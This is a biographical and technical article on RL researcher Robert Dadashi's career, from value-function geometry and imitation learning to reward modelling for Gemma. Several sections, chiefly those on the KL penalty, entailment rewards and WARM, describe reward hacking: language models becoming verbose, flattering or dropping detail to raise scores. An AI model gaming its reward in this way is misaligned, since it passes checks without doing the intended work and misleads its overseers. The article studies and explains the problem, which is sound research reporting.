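# Robert Dadashi: from reinforcement learning at Google Brain to post-training at Google DeepMind

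## The public record of Dadashi's career

Robert Dadashi is a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind in Paris whose field is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Since late 2023, Dadashi has led the last stage of training for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The job title and the Gemma role come from Dadashi's own web page, *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*.

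The work bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, because post-training largely determines how a released model behaves, including how well it follows instructions and which requests it refuses. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo in an open-weight model because Google cannot recall or correct the copies people have already downloaded.

### Reinforcement learning, post-training and RLHF

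Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from an agent in an uncertain environment. At each time step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward; Sebag (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets the problem out this way in a university lecture that draws partly on slides by Olivier Pietquin, later one of Dadashi's regular co-authors. Take a cook who starts work in a canteen. Each morning the cook looks over the storeroom (the state) and picks a dish (the action), and the reward is how much the diners eat. The cook's rule for getting from storeroom to dish is the policy. Nobody tells the cook what the right dish would have been, and a choice can have late effects, since using up the vegetables today spoils tomorrow's menu. RL therefore aims at the total of present and future rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for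 less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. Before any RL, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It can then continue many kinds of text, good and bad, but it hasn't been trained to do what a user asks. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model follow instructions and behave as intended. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, followed by some form of reinforcement learning, according to Naver Labs Europe's talk announcement *Post training LLMs in 2026*.

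The difficulty with that second step is the reward. A program can check whether a sum is right, but no program can simply look up whether a letter of condolence is any good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by asking people. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual formulation it gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

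$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, and a large gap gives near certainty. Finally the language model practises against the reward model, adjusting its policy $\pi$ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

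The first term is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, applied as a penalty with weight $\beta$.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates the raters. Suppose the canteen replaces its diners with a taster who has learned their preferences from a few hundred comparisons and slightly overrates salt. A cook who practises long enough against that taster will learn to oversalt the food. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward used in training without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The penalty keeps the cook close to known recipes, which limits the damage but also limits what the cook can learn, and much of Dadashi's later research concerns that trade-off.

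RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. The DevConf.US overview *Language Model Post-Training in 2025* (2025) lists it alongside direct preference optimization, which trains on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and group relative policy optimization, which scores several responses to the same prompt against each other.

### Work before Google

One paper, *Boosting Model Performance through Differentially Private Model Aggregation* (Collet, Dadashi and colleagues, 2018), documents work unrelated to RL that Dadashi did before joining Google. It addresses a problem at Bluecore, which sells marketing software to online shops. Bluecore predicts, among other things, whether a shop's customer will soon buy something. A new client has too little data for good predictions in its first months. The other clients together have plenty, but they do not want to share it.

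The proposed answer uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a procedure's output hardly depends on any one person's record. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single entry and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in E] + \delta.$$

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ small, somebody who sees the output can barely tell whether a given customer was in the data at all.

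Collet and colleagues compared two ways of meeting this condition, both for logistic regression, a simple model that outputs the probability of a yes-or-no event. One method scales every customer's data to a length of at most one, trains the model while keeping its weights inside a ball of fixed radius, and adds random noise to the finished weights. No single customer can move those weights far, so fairly little noise is enough to hide any one customer. The other adds a random term to the training objective, stops when the solution is close enough to optimal, and then adds noise again. The new client's own data, which need no protection from that client, are used to fit the combined model.

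The test used records from 38 retailers, with 19 features per customer and a label for whether the customer bought something within the next 15 days. To imitate a new client, the team kept only the last month of a retailer's data. Compared with a model without the pooled information, the first method improved performance by 9.72% on average and the second by 4.85%. These gains are useful for a shop, but the test covered only one industry and a very simple kind of model.

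The paper's title page lists Dadashi's affiliation as Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, with a footnote that the work dates from Dadashi's time at Bluecore. The e-mail address matches the one on the homepage, so this is the same person. Dadashi had joined Google by November 2018, when the paper appeared. The author list doesn't show how much of the work was Dadashi's own, because the seven names are in alphabetical order.

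Some later papers give his surname as Dadashi-Tazehozi. ML Anthology lists two papers under that name, the conference versions of WARM (2024) and BOND (2025), both on RL for language models. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists both names as the same person. No record of a degree has been found under either name.

### From Google Brain to Google DeepMind

Slides for the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) list Dadashi as an AI resident at Google Brain in Montreal. The residency was a training post in machine-learning research. Dadashi's own account is the only source for most of the exact roles that followed.

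| Date | Post or work | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2018 | Google Brain, after Bluecore | Collet and colleagues |
| 2019 | AI resident, Montreal | ICML slides |
| 2019 to 2022 | Research on RL | Dadashi's homepage; papers in dblp |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | RLHF for Bard, Google's first chatbot, now the Gemini app | Homepage only |
| April 2023 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind | Company event |
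| From late 2023 | Leads post-training of Gemma | Homepage for the role; papers for the participation |
| Early 2025 | Leads post-training of Gemini Nano v3, a model for phones | Homepage only |
| Undated | Senior Staff Research Scientist, Paris | Homepage only |

The homepage is undated, but it mentions the Pixel 10, which Google released in August 2025, so the text is probably not much older than that. Dadashi may have changed title or project since. His Google Research profile lists ten papers from 2021 to 2023 but has no biography, so it doesn't show which positions he held or when.

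The date of Dadashi's move from Montreal to Paris is also uncertain, but his co-authored papers give a rough idea. In June 2020 he appeared on his last paper with Marc Bellemare, the senior figure of the Montreal period, and on two papers with Léonard Hussenot, Matthieu Geist and Pietquin. Geist belonged to Google Brain in France, so Dadashi was working with the French group by the middle of 2020, wherever he was based.

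Dadashi claims on the homepage to have "led fundamental research" between 2019 and 2022 in four areas: distributional RL (predicting the whole spread of possible returns rather than just their average), imitation learning (learning to act from an expert's recorded behaviour), offline RL (learning from a fixed set of recorded data) and RLHF. The publications support this unevenly. dblp lists 21 distinct works by Dadashi from 2018 to 2025. Dadashi is first author of four, all published between 2019 and 2022. Three of those four concern imitation or offline data, so the claim is solid in those areas. One listed paper has distributional RL in its title, with Mark Rowland as first author and Dadashi second.

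The list includes no RLHF papers from those years. The first listed paper on training a language model dates from June 2023, and its reward came from an automatic test of whether a summary agrees with its source, not from human raters. Companies often keep such work unpublished, especially when they are preparing a product, as Google was with Bard. But the claim that Dadashi led RLHF research before 2023 rests on Dadashi's word.

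Author order is a crude measure of contribution. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, but the order can change for reasons that are never made public. Bellemare is listed last of five on the 2019 preprint of *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, Dadashi's first paper as lead author, but second in the conference proceedings.

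### Collaborators

Bellemare co-wrote four of the 21 works, all from 2019 and 2020. Bellemare writes on a personal site about building the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games that became a standard test for RL, and developing distributional RL at DeepMind and then Google Brain. In 2023 Bellemare co-founded Reliant AI, which made software for the drug industry. Cohere, a language-model company, bought it in 2026.

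Geist and Pietquin were Dadashi's senior collaborators in the next period. From June 2020 to the summer of 2023, he co-wrote eleven works with Geist and nine with Pietquin. Geist came from French academia, with a doctorate in applied mathematics from Metz and a professorship at the University of Lorraine. According to Earth Species Project's *Matthieu Geist*, he was one of the first members of Google Brain in France, spent some time at Cohere, and is now a principal scientist at Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies machine learning to animal communication.

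Dadashi's most frequent co-author by far is Hussenot, with fifteen joint works. Hussenot was second author on Dadashi's imitation papers, led two related papers that Dadashi co-authored, and stayed with the group when it turned to language models. Nino Vieillard and Olivier Bachem did too. Both began publishing with Dadashi in 2021, on offline RL and imitation learning, and were still co-authors in 2025. Bachem is listed last, usually the supervisor's position, on BOND and WARP, two language-model papers from 2024.

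Johan Ferret and Alexandre Ramé began publishing with Dadashi only once he was working on language models. Ferret's first paper with him was the summarisation paper of June 2023, and Ramé's was WARM, in January 2024. Ramé led both WARM and WARP, the papers on weight averaging, which combines several trained networks into one by averaging their parameters. Dadashi and all five of these colleagues, from Hussenot to Ramé, co-authored the July 2025 report on MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma.

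### Public statements

Dadashi has published few opinions. The homepage is a list of projects, and its only expression of feeling is that Dadashi is "very proud to be a contributor of the Acme library", an open-source collection of RL components from DeepMind. It contains no comment on alignment, the risks of AI or whether companies should release model weights. An account under the name Robert Dadashi on Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish open models, lists membership of Google's organisation and five papers, including the reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Its interests field reads "None yet". No talk or interview in which Dadashi discusses these questions has turned up either, and leading the post-training of an open-weight model does not show what Dadashi thinks about them.

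## Proofs and simulation experiments in reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2022

### The shape of the set of value functions

During the Montreal residency, Dadashi worked on the theory of RL. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) studies how a policy's value function changes when the policy changes. The value function gives the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from each starting state. In a problem with two states, it is a pair of numbers and can be drawn as a point on a plane. The paper studies the shape that the points for all possible policies form.

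The Bellman equation leads from a policy to its point. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Let the vector $r_\pi$ hold the expected immediate rewards under policy $\pi$, and let the matrix $P^\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Then

$$V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P^\pi V^\pi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r_\pi .$$

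This map is not linear, as a small example from the paper makes clear. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or leave for a reward of 1 and reach a final state where nothing more happens. If it leaves with probability $m$ at each step, the Bellman equation is $V = m + \gamma(1-m)V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{m}{1-\gamma(1-m)} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a leaving probability of $m = 0.1$ gives a value of 0.53, $m = 0.5$ gives 0.91, and $m = 1$ gives the maximum value of 1. An agent that seldom leaves still does fairly well because it gets another chance at every step. Equal changes in the policy therefore produce very unequal changes in value, but all the points lie on one straight segment because the final state is always worth 0.

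The line theorem extends this to any finite problem. Fix the policy in every state except one, call it $s$, and let it vary freely there. The value functions then form a straight line segment. At each end of the segment is a policy that always takes the same action in $s$, and along the way no state's value rises while another's falls. The reason is short. If $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ only in $s$, subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

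$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} = (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\big[\,r_{\pi'} - r_\pi + \gamma (P^{\pi'} - P^{\pi})V^{\pi'}\big].$$

The bracket is zero in every entry except the one for $s$, because the two policies act alike everywhere else. The difference is therefore always a multiple of the same column of the inverse matrix, which makes the set a line. That column counts discounted future visits to $s$, so its entries are never negative and all values move in the same direction. Dadashi and colleagues conceded that the theorem might not surprise experts, and claimed only to be the first to point it out.

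The main result is that the full set of value functions is a polytope, which in this paper means a finite union of convex bodies with flat faces. If the policy is free in $k$ states, the value functions lie in a flat space of $k$ dimensions. Every value function on the boundary of the set comes from a policy that always takes one particular action in at least one of those states. A finite problem has finitely many state-action pairs, so finitely many flat pieces contain the whole boundary. Each piece is the value set of a smaller problem with one fewer free state, and the argument repeats until only line segments remain.

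The union need not be convex. In one of the paper's two-state, two-action problems, with discount 0.9, solving the Bellman equation gives the four deterministic policies values of about (0.16, 1.89), (−0.81, 1.26), (−0.95, −0.35) and (−2.47, −1.71). Two of the segments between these points cross near (−0.88, 0.46), and the set looks like a bow tie. It is not convex because no policy has the values halfway between the second and fourth points. At the crossing, two policies that differ in both states have the same value function.

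Dadashi and colleagues used this bow tie to track how standard algorithms learn. Value iteration, which updates values without keeping an explicit policy, moved outside the shape, so its intermediate values did not correspond to any policy. Policy iteration jumped from corner to corner. Policy gradient, which adjusts the policy in the direction of higher reward, slowed sharply near the boundary, where its gradients vanish. Adding a bonus for randomness sped it up but left the final policy slightly short of the best. The narrow waist of the bow tie did not seem to slow any of the algorithms.

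The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which the agent sees the true state. The team left open what happens with continuous states or actions, and with neural networks that only approximate the values. Under partial observation, two states can look identical to an agent without memory. The agent must then behave the same way in both, so its policy cannot be varied in one state alone. Anderson and Montúfar (2026) proved in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* that polynomial inequalities describe the set of value functions in this case, so its boundary can curve. They also found isolated local maxima, where an algorithm that accepts only small improvements can get stuck below the best policy.

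The line theorem has also led to an algorithm. Ordinary policy iteration picks a new action by looking one step ahead with the old values, which can leave it partway along a segment. The algorithm in Wu and De Loera's *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead computes the true value of each candidate action, goes straight to the end of the segment, and updates all values before moving to the next state. Its bound on the number of iterations, of order $\frac{|A|}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ for $|A|$ actions, equals the best known bound for policy iteration. On random problems with 100 to 1,000 states, it needed fewer iterations than policy iteration in almost all tests, and the difference grew with the number of actions. The algorithm requires all the transition probabilities, so it cannot be used for most problems to which people apply RL.

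### Representations and return distributions

Dadashi co-authored two other papers in 2019. One of them, *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), built directly on the polytope. The team looked for a short list of features per state that could approximate the value function of every policy, and judged each list by its worst error. This error always occurs at an outer corner of the polytope, so only the value functions at corners matter. For $n$ states, at most $2^n$ of these are relevant, but that is too many to list, and finding even one can be computationally intractable. The team therefore sampled 1,000 of them in a small grid world of four rooms and trained a network with 16 features to predict them. The resulting features corresponded to rooms and paths between distant places. Policies learned from such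 features did about as well as policies built on an established method, and much better than those built on features trained to predict one value function. The team called the algorithm, as it stood, of limited practical relevance. The paper lists individual contributions and credits Dadashi with work on both the theory and the experiments.

The other paper concerns distributional RL. A program cannot store an arbitrary distribution of returns, so it keeps a few summary statistics and updates them with a version of the Bellman equation. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) worked out which statistics can be updated this way without error. Among statistics that are averages of some function of the return, the only finite sets that can be updated exactly are in effect the moments: the mean, the mean square and so on. Quantiles,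 which some of the most successful methods use, cannot be updated exactly, although the error shrinks as the program tracks more of them.

The same team then tried expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. A naive version failed because it treated the statistics as sample returns, and the predicted spread shrank to zero. The corrected version first constructs a distribution that fits the current statistics, then updates from it. On 57 Atari games, it reached a higher mean score relative to human players than a quantile method did, using 11 statistics where the quantile method used 200. The scores average only three runs per method.

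### Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning

By the middle of 2020 Dadashi had turned from value functions to imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's behaviour because nobody supplies a reward. The simplest form trains a network to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. The network tends to drift because a small mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy. Adversarial imitation deals with this by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewarding the agent when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Two networks that learn against each other are hard to tune, and the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

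Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, removed the discriminator. Their method, PWIL, compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's by the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to move earth from a set of heaps into a set of holes. Each of the agent's $T$ steps is a heap of mass $1/T$, and each of the expert's $D$ recorded steps is a hole with room for $1/D$.

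The exact distance requires the agent's whole episode, but RL works better with a reward at every step. PWIL therefore matches greedily:

1. The agent takes an action, which creates a new heap at its current combination of state and action.
2. The algorithm moves the heap into the nearest expert hole that still has room. If the hole fills up, the algorithm removes it and carries the rest to the next nearest.
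3. The cost $c$ of the step is the mass moved times the distance covered.
4. A decreasing function turns the cost into a reward, and the agent learns from it by ordinary RL. In the locomotion tests the reward was $5\exp\!\big(-5Tc/\sqrt{d}\big)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action.
5. All the holes open again at the start of the next episode.

Suppose the expert visited the points 0 and 1 on a line, and the agent visits 0.2 and then 0.1. Each point has mass one half. The algorithm matches 0.2 to its nearest expert point, 0, at a distance of 0.2. The agent's second step must then be matched to 1, at a distance of 0.9, so the average distance is $(0.2+0.9)/2 = 0.55$. With hindsight, it would be better to match 0.2 to 1 and 0.1 to 0, for an average of $(0.8+0.1)/2 = 0.45$. The best matching gives the true distance between agent and expert. The greedy matching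 is one of the permitted matchings, so its average is an upper bound on that distance, and an agent that brings the bound close to zero must also come close to the expert.

In this example, the first step earns a reward of 1.84 and the second about 0.06, even though the second step, at 0.1, is closer to an expert point than the first, at 0.2. The second reward is low because the agent has already used up the expert's visit to 0 and has to go to 1 to earn more. When the team let expert points be used any number of times, so that an agent could keep earning reward by staying near one of them, performance fell markedly on three of the six tasks.

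Those six tasks are standard exercises in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One has an arm that reaches for a target, and the other five have simulated bodies that learn to move, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. The expert was another RL agent, trained on each task's real reward. The team gave PWIL 1, 4 or 11 of the expert's episodes and, for all tasks except the arm, kept only one step in 20 to make simple copying fail. They compared PWIL mainly with DAC, then a leading adversarial method, and ran each method ten times.

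| Task | Final performance of PWIL against DAC |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid | Better |
| Walker2d | Similar |
| Reacher (the arm) | Worse |

PWIL's most striking result was on the humanoid, where it scored above 7,000 with a single thinned-out demonstration. No earlier method had managed this. At that score the figure runs, while at 5,000 it may only stand. DAC did poorly on the humanoid, but its inventors had never tested it there, and Dadashi's team had searched for the settings themselves. On three tasks DAC needed fewer interactions than PWIL to learn, not counting the trial runs needed to tune DAC.

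One weak point of PWIL is its measure of distance between two situations. The team used a plain geometric distance, with each coordinate rescaled by its spread in the expert data. Without the rescaling, results dropped on every task but one. The team also tested PWIL on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, using camera images. A distance between raw images would make little sense, so they first trained a network on 25 human demonstrations to recognise corresponding moments in different videos. The agent learned to open the door reliably from images alone when distances were measured between the network's representations of them.

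The experiments used the Acme library, which also provided the learning agent for the locomotion tasks and the template for describing the algorithm. Dadashi is the paper's first and corresponding author, so he can fairly be credited with much of PWIL.

### Testing imitation when the reward is unknown

Simulators make such studies possible. A team can repeat a run ten times from different random starts, and it can hide the task's real reward during training, then use it to score the result. The tasks that most need imitation can't be scored this way, because nobody can write down their reward. A simulated body also has no worn joints, and an expert that is itself a trained program behaves more regularly than a person. Success in MuJoCo is good evidence that an algorithm can learn to match a given behaviour, but it is little evidence of how well the algorithm would handle a physical robot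 or messy human data.

Two of the 2021 papers on Dadashi's Google Research profile address parts of this problem. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini and colleagues, including Dadashi, implemented more than 50 design choices from the literature in one program. They trained over 500,000 agents, using both human and synthetic demonstrations, to see which choices affect performance. The scale was useful because researchers had rarely tested these choices together, and a comparison like the one between PWIL and DAC depends heavily on how well each method is tuned.

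*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, which Hussenot led, is about tuning. Most imitation researchers choose settings such as the learning rate by checking the true reward. Anyone who had that reward could train on it directly, so the practice gives results that a real user could not reproduce. Hussenot, Dadashi and their colleagues tried substitutes that need no reward. Some led to good performance, but which ones worked depended on the algorithm and the task. One natural candidate is the Wasserstein distance to the demonstrations, which had already been recommended in the PWIL paper as a measure of performance when the reward is unknown.

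### Action quantization from demonstrations

Human demonstrations cause a particular difficulty, because people do different things in the same situation. Faced with an obstacle, one person goes left and another goes right, and a network trained to minimise its average error goes straight ahead. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, made use of this variety. Their method, AQuaDem, trains a network to propose $K$ candidate actions $\Psi_1(s), \dots, \Psi_K(s)$ for each state $s$. For a recorded human action $a$ the network minimises

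$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Psi_k(s) - a\rVert^2}{\tau}\right).$$

With a small temperature $\tau$, the loss is low as long as one candidate is close to what the person did, so the other candidates can cover other behaviors. With $K=1$, the method reduces to plain copying. Once the candidates are fixed, an RL algorithm for discrete actions learns which one to pick.

AQuaDem makes the search much smaller. The simulated hand in the team's tests has at least 24 controls, and even two positions per control would give over 16 million combinations. AQuaDem worked best with only ten to choose from. The team gave it 25 human demonstrations per task, recorded in virtual reality, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. After a million interactions, it succeeded far more often than the other methods at opening a door, turning a pen and hammering a nail. All the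 methods did badly at carrying a ball to a changing target. With separate tuning and longer training, AQuaDem reached a 50% success rate on that task, while the others still failed.

On the door task, the rival methods collected more reward than AQuaDem but did not succeed more often. They slapped the handle and yanked the door back, which no demonstrator had done. AQuaDem can choose only from actions that resemble human ones, so it stayed closer to the demonstrators' behavior. The same restriction can exclude the best policy if the demonstrations are poor. Dadashi and colleagues also reported gains in pure imitation, and with recordings of people playing without a set task. Dadashi and Hussenot share equal credit for the paper.

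### Learning from fixed data

Offline RL is risky because an algorithm can misjudge actions that the recorded data do not cover. The cook from the canteen would have the same problem planning next year's menu from an old logbook, without serving any test meals. The cook could overrate an untried dish and would have no feedback from diners to correct the mistake. An RL algorithm is especially prone to this error because it searches for the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

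Dadashi co-wrote papers on two methods that keep the policy near its data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (2021), of which he is first author, the team addressed the weak point of PWIL by learning the measure of distance from the recorded transitions. A pseudometric is a distance that may be zero between two different points, which is useful when two situations look different but lead to the same results. The algorithm finds how far a proposed action is from the nearest recorded one and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance. The team proved that the distance-learning procedure converges and tested the method on simulated hands and walking bodies.

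Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues reached a similar end by a simpler route in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2022). RL researchers often encourage an agent to explore by paying it a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Offline, unfamiliar actions are the ones to avoid, so the team subtracted the bonus:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - b(s,a).$$

They obtained $b$ by training a network to reconstruct the recorded data and measuring its error, which is large for anything unlike that data. The resulting agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on simulated locomotion and manipulation. The team also connected the subtraction to the more common approach of penalising a policy directly for moving away from the data, which is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF.

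## Experiments on rewards for language models, 2023 to 2025

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Offline RL methods keep a policy near its recorded data because value estimates are unreliable away from that data. When Dadashi's group began training language models, it had a similar problem with reward models, which are reliable only for text that resembles their training data. RL pushes the policy towards text that does not. The answers improve at first, but then reward hacking begins, and they become long-winded, ungrammatical or flattering to the user while the score keeps rising.

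The KL penalty limits this, and the mathematics shows what it costs. For a penalty weight $\beta$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy under the RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reward model overrates one response by 0.5, then $\beta = 1$ makes that response about 1.6 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 148. But a large $\beta$ also reduces the effect of real differences in quality, so much of what the reward model gets right goes unused.

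In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on a Gemma model with about 7 billion parameters. Without a penalty, the score rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 training steps and the team stopped the run. The score levelled off at −0.62 with $\beta = 0.1$ and at −0.46 with $\beta = 0.01$. Four papers that Dadashi co-wrote in 2023 and 2024 aim for a better trade-off, two by changing the reward and two by changing how the policy learns from it.

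### A reward for factual consistency

The first of them used no human raters. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce summaries that contain only what the source article supports. One text entails another when the second follows from the first, and classifiers that detect this already existed. The team took one with 11 billion parameters and used as the reward the logarithm of its probability that the article entails the summary. The reward is about −0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about −4.6 when it is 0.01. The policy receives it once, at the end of the summary. A KL term keeps the policy close to a summariser that the team had already trained by imitation.

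Imitation was a large part of the problem, because a model learns to make things up when it copies summaries containing facts that aren't in the source text. The main dataset, XSum, consists of about 200,000 BBC articles, with each article's opening sentence serving as the reference summary. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article never repeats, and earlier research had found that only about 20% of them follow from the remaining text.

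The team trained one version with a KL weight of 0.2 and one with 0.1. Human raters then answered yes-or-no questions about 100 summaries from each model, with three raters per summary.

| 11-billion-parameter model | Before RL | KL weight 0.2 | KL weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds the summary supported | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters find it supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
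| Raters find it covers what matters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Word overlap with the BBC sentence (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

The two versions also differed in how randomly they sampled their words, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap between them. The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the policy was trained to score well on the same classifier. The raters' judgments are better evidence, and the share of summaries they found supported doubled. RL also made much better use of the classifier than filtering did. When the team used the classifier to remove unsupported training examples and trained by imitation on the rest, raters found only 31.3% of the summaries supported.

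Still, the gap between 94.7% and 56.6% is large. By majority vote, raters found fault with 39 of the 100 summaries from the more lightly penalised model. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition that was not in the article, such as a name, a number or a job title. The classifier had accepted most of them, and RL cannot remove errors that the reward does not detect.

The policy also learned to avoid risky claims by leaving out details. Roit and colleagues picked 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training and compared the versions before and after. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one. For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Raters judged the shorter summaries better at covering what mattered, but they were answering a yes-or-no question about the main points,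 which can't measure how much detail a reader has lost. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings, cut its summaries to half the length of the BBC sentences, which is plain reward hacking. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters did not do this.

The first three authors, Paul Roit, Johan Ferret and Lior Shani, share equal credit. Dadashi is sixth of nineteen, in a group listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't show what he contributed.

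### Weight averaging: WARM and WARP

Few qualities have a ready-made classifier, so most post-training still needs a reward model trained on comparisons. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) attribute reward hacking to two problems. First, the policy's outputs drift away from the text used to train the reward model. Second, the comparisons are noisy. Tired raters rely on easy signs of quality such as length, bullet points or politeness, and raters in one well-known dataset agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

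The usual remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. WARM averages the models themselves. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the parameters of $M$ reward models, WARM uses the single network with parameters

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i .$$

It is surprising that this works at all. A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, and two networks trained separately from scratch can't usually be averaged, even when they start from the same random numbers. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are different because they stay in the same region of parameter space. Merging two light revisions of the same draft is much easier than merging two drafts written independently. Machine-learning researchers call the property linear mode connectivity. For a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,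 it means that

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2),$$

where Acc is the share of comparisons that a model gets right. Ramé and colleagues checked this by experiment and did not prove it.

The models must also differ, or averaging them would not help. The team trained each one on the data in a different order and varied the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). They also started the models from checkpoints taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of the same supervised fine-tuning run. All the models shared one final layer, trained in advance, which kept them similar enough to average.

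Averaging scores and averaging parameters require the same amount of training, since both need $M$ trained models. WARM saves memory and computation afterwards because it runs a single network on each response the policy produces, while an ensemble of six must keep six networks in memory and run them all.

The two methods also react differently to bad labels. When the team swapped the labels on 25% of the training comparisons, the averaged network reproduced fewer of the false labels than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate on the correct training labels. On summaries from new sources it was more accurate, though only by a fraction of a percentage point in the example the paper plots.

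A simplified model explains why. Suppose each training run learns a given feature of the text with probability $p$. To affect the score, the feature must pass through two layers, one that detects it and one that uses it. An ensemble averages finished scores, so the feature ends up with weight $p$. Averaging parameters averages each layer separately, so the weight is $p \times p = p^2$. The weight of a feature learned in nine runs out of ten drops only from 0.9 to 0.81, while that of a quirk learned from a mislabelled example in one run out of ten drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The derivation assumes features that don't overlap and an unlimited number of models, so it explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it in real networks.

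The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with comparisons labelled by a large language model, PaLM-L, instead of human raters. A reward model that was larger and more accurate than the ones being tested served as a control, and the policy was never trained on it. In every setting the control score rose and then collapsed, which is the characteristic sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Going from six models to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak score, perhaps because the last four models were the least accurate.

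The best policy trained with WARM, using six models, beat a policy trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The gap looks far smaller against the model from which both had started, which ordinary RL beat 98.5% of the time and RL with WARM beat 99.8% of the time, according to Ramé's slides titled *WARM*. The direct comparison is more informative because both policies beat the starting model almost every time. PaLM-L judged all these comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so the experiment shows that WARM recovers PaLM-L's preferences better than a single reward model does. The argument that people would agree is based on earlier findings that this kind of AI labelling matches human choices about as well as people match each other's.

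Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. If all the reward models score long summaries higher, so will their average, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledged. In the simplified model such a feature has $p = 1$, so squaring $p$ doesn't reduce it. Shared errors are likely because the models have the same pretraining and raters. An ensemble has some advantages here because it can mix different architectures, and disagreement among its members can serve as a warning.

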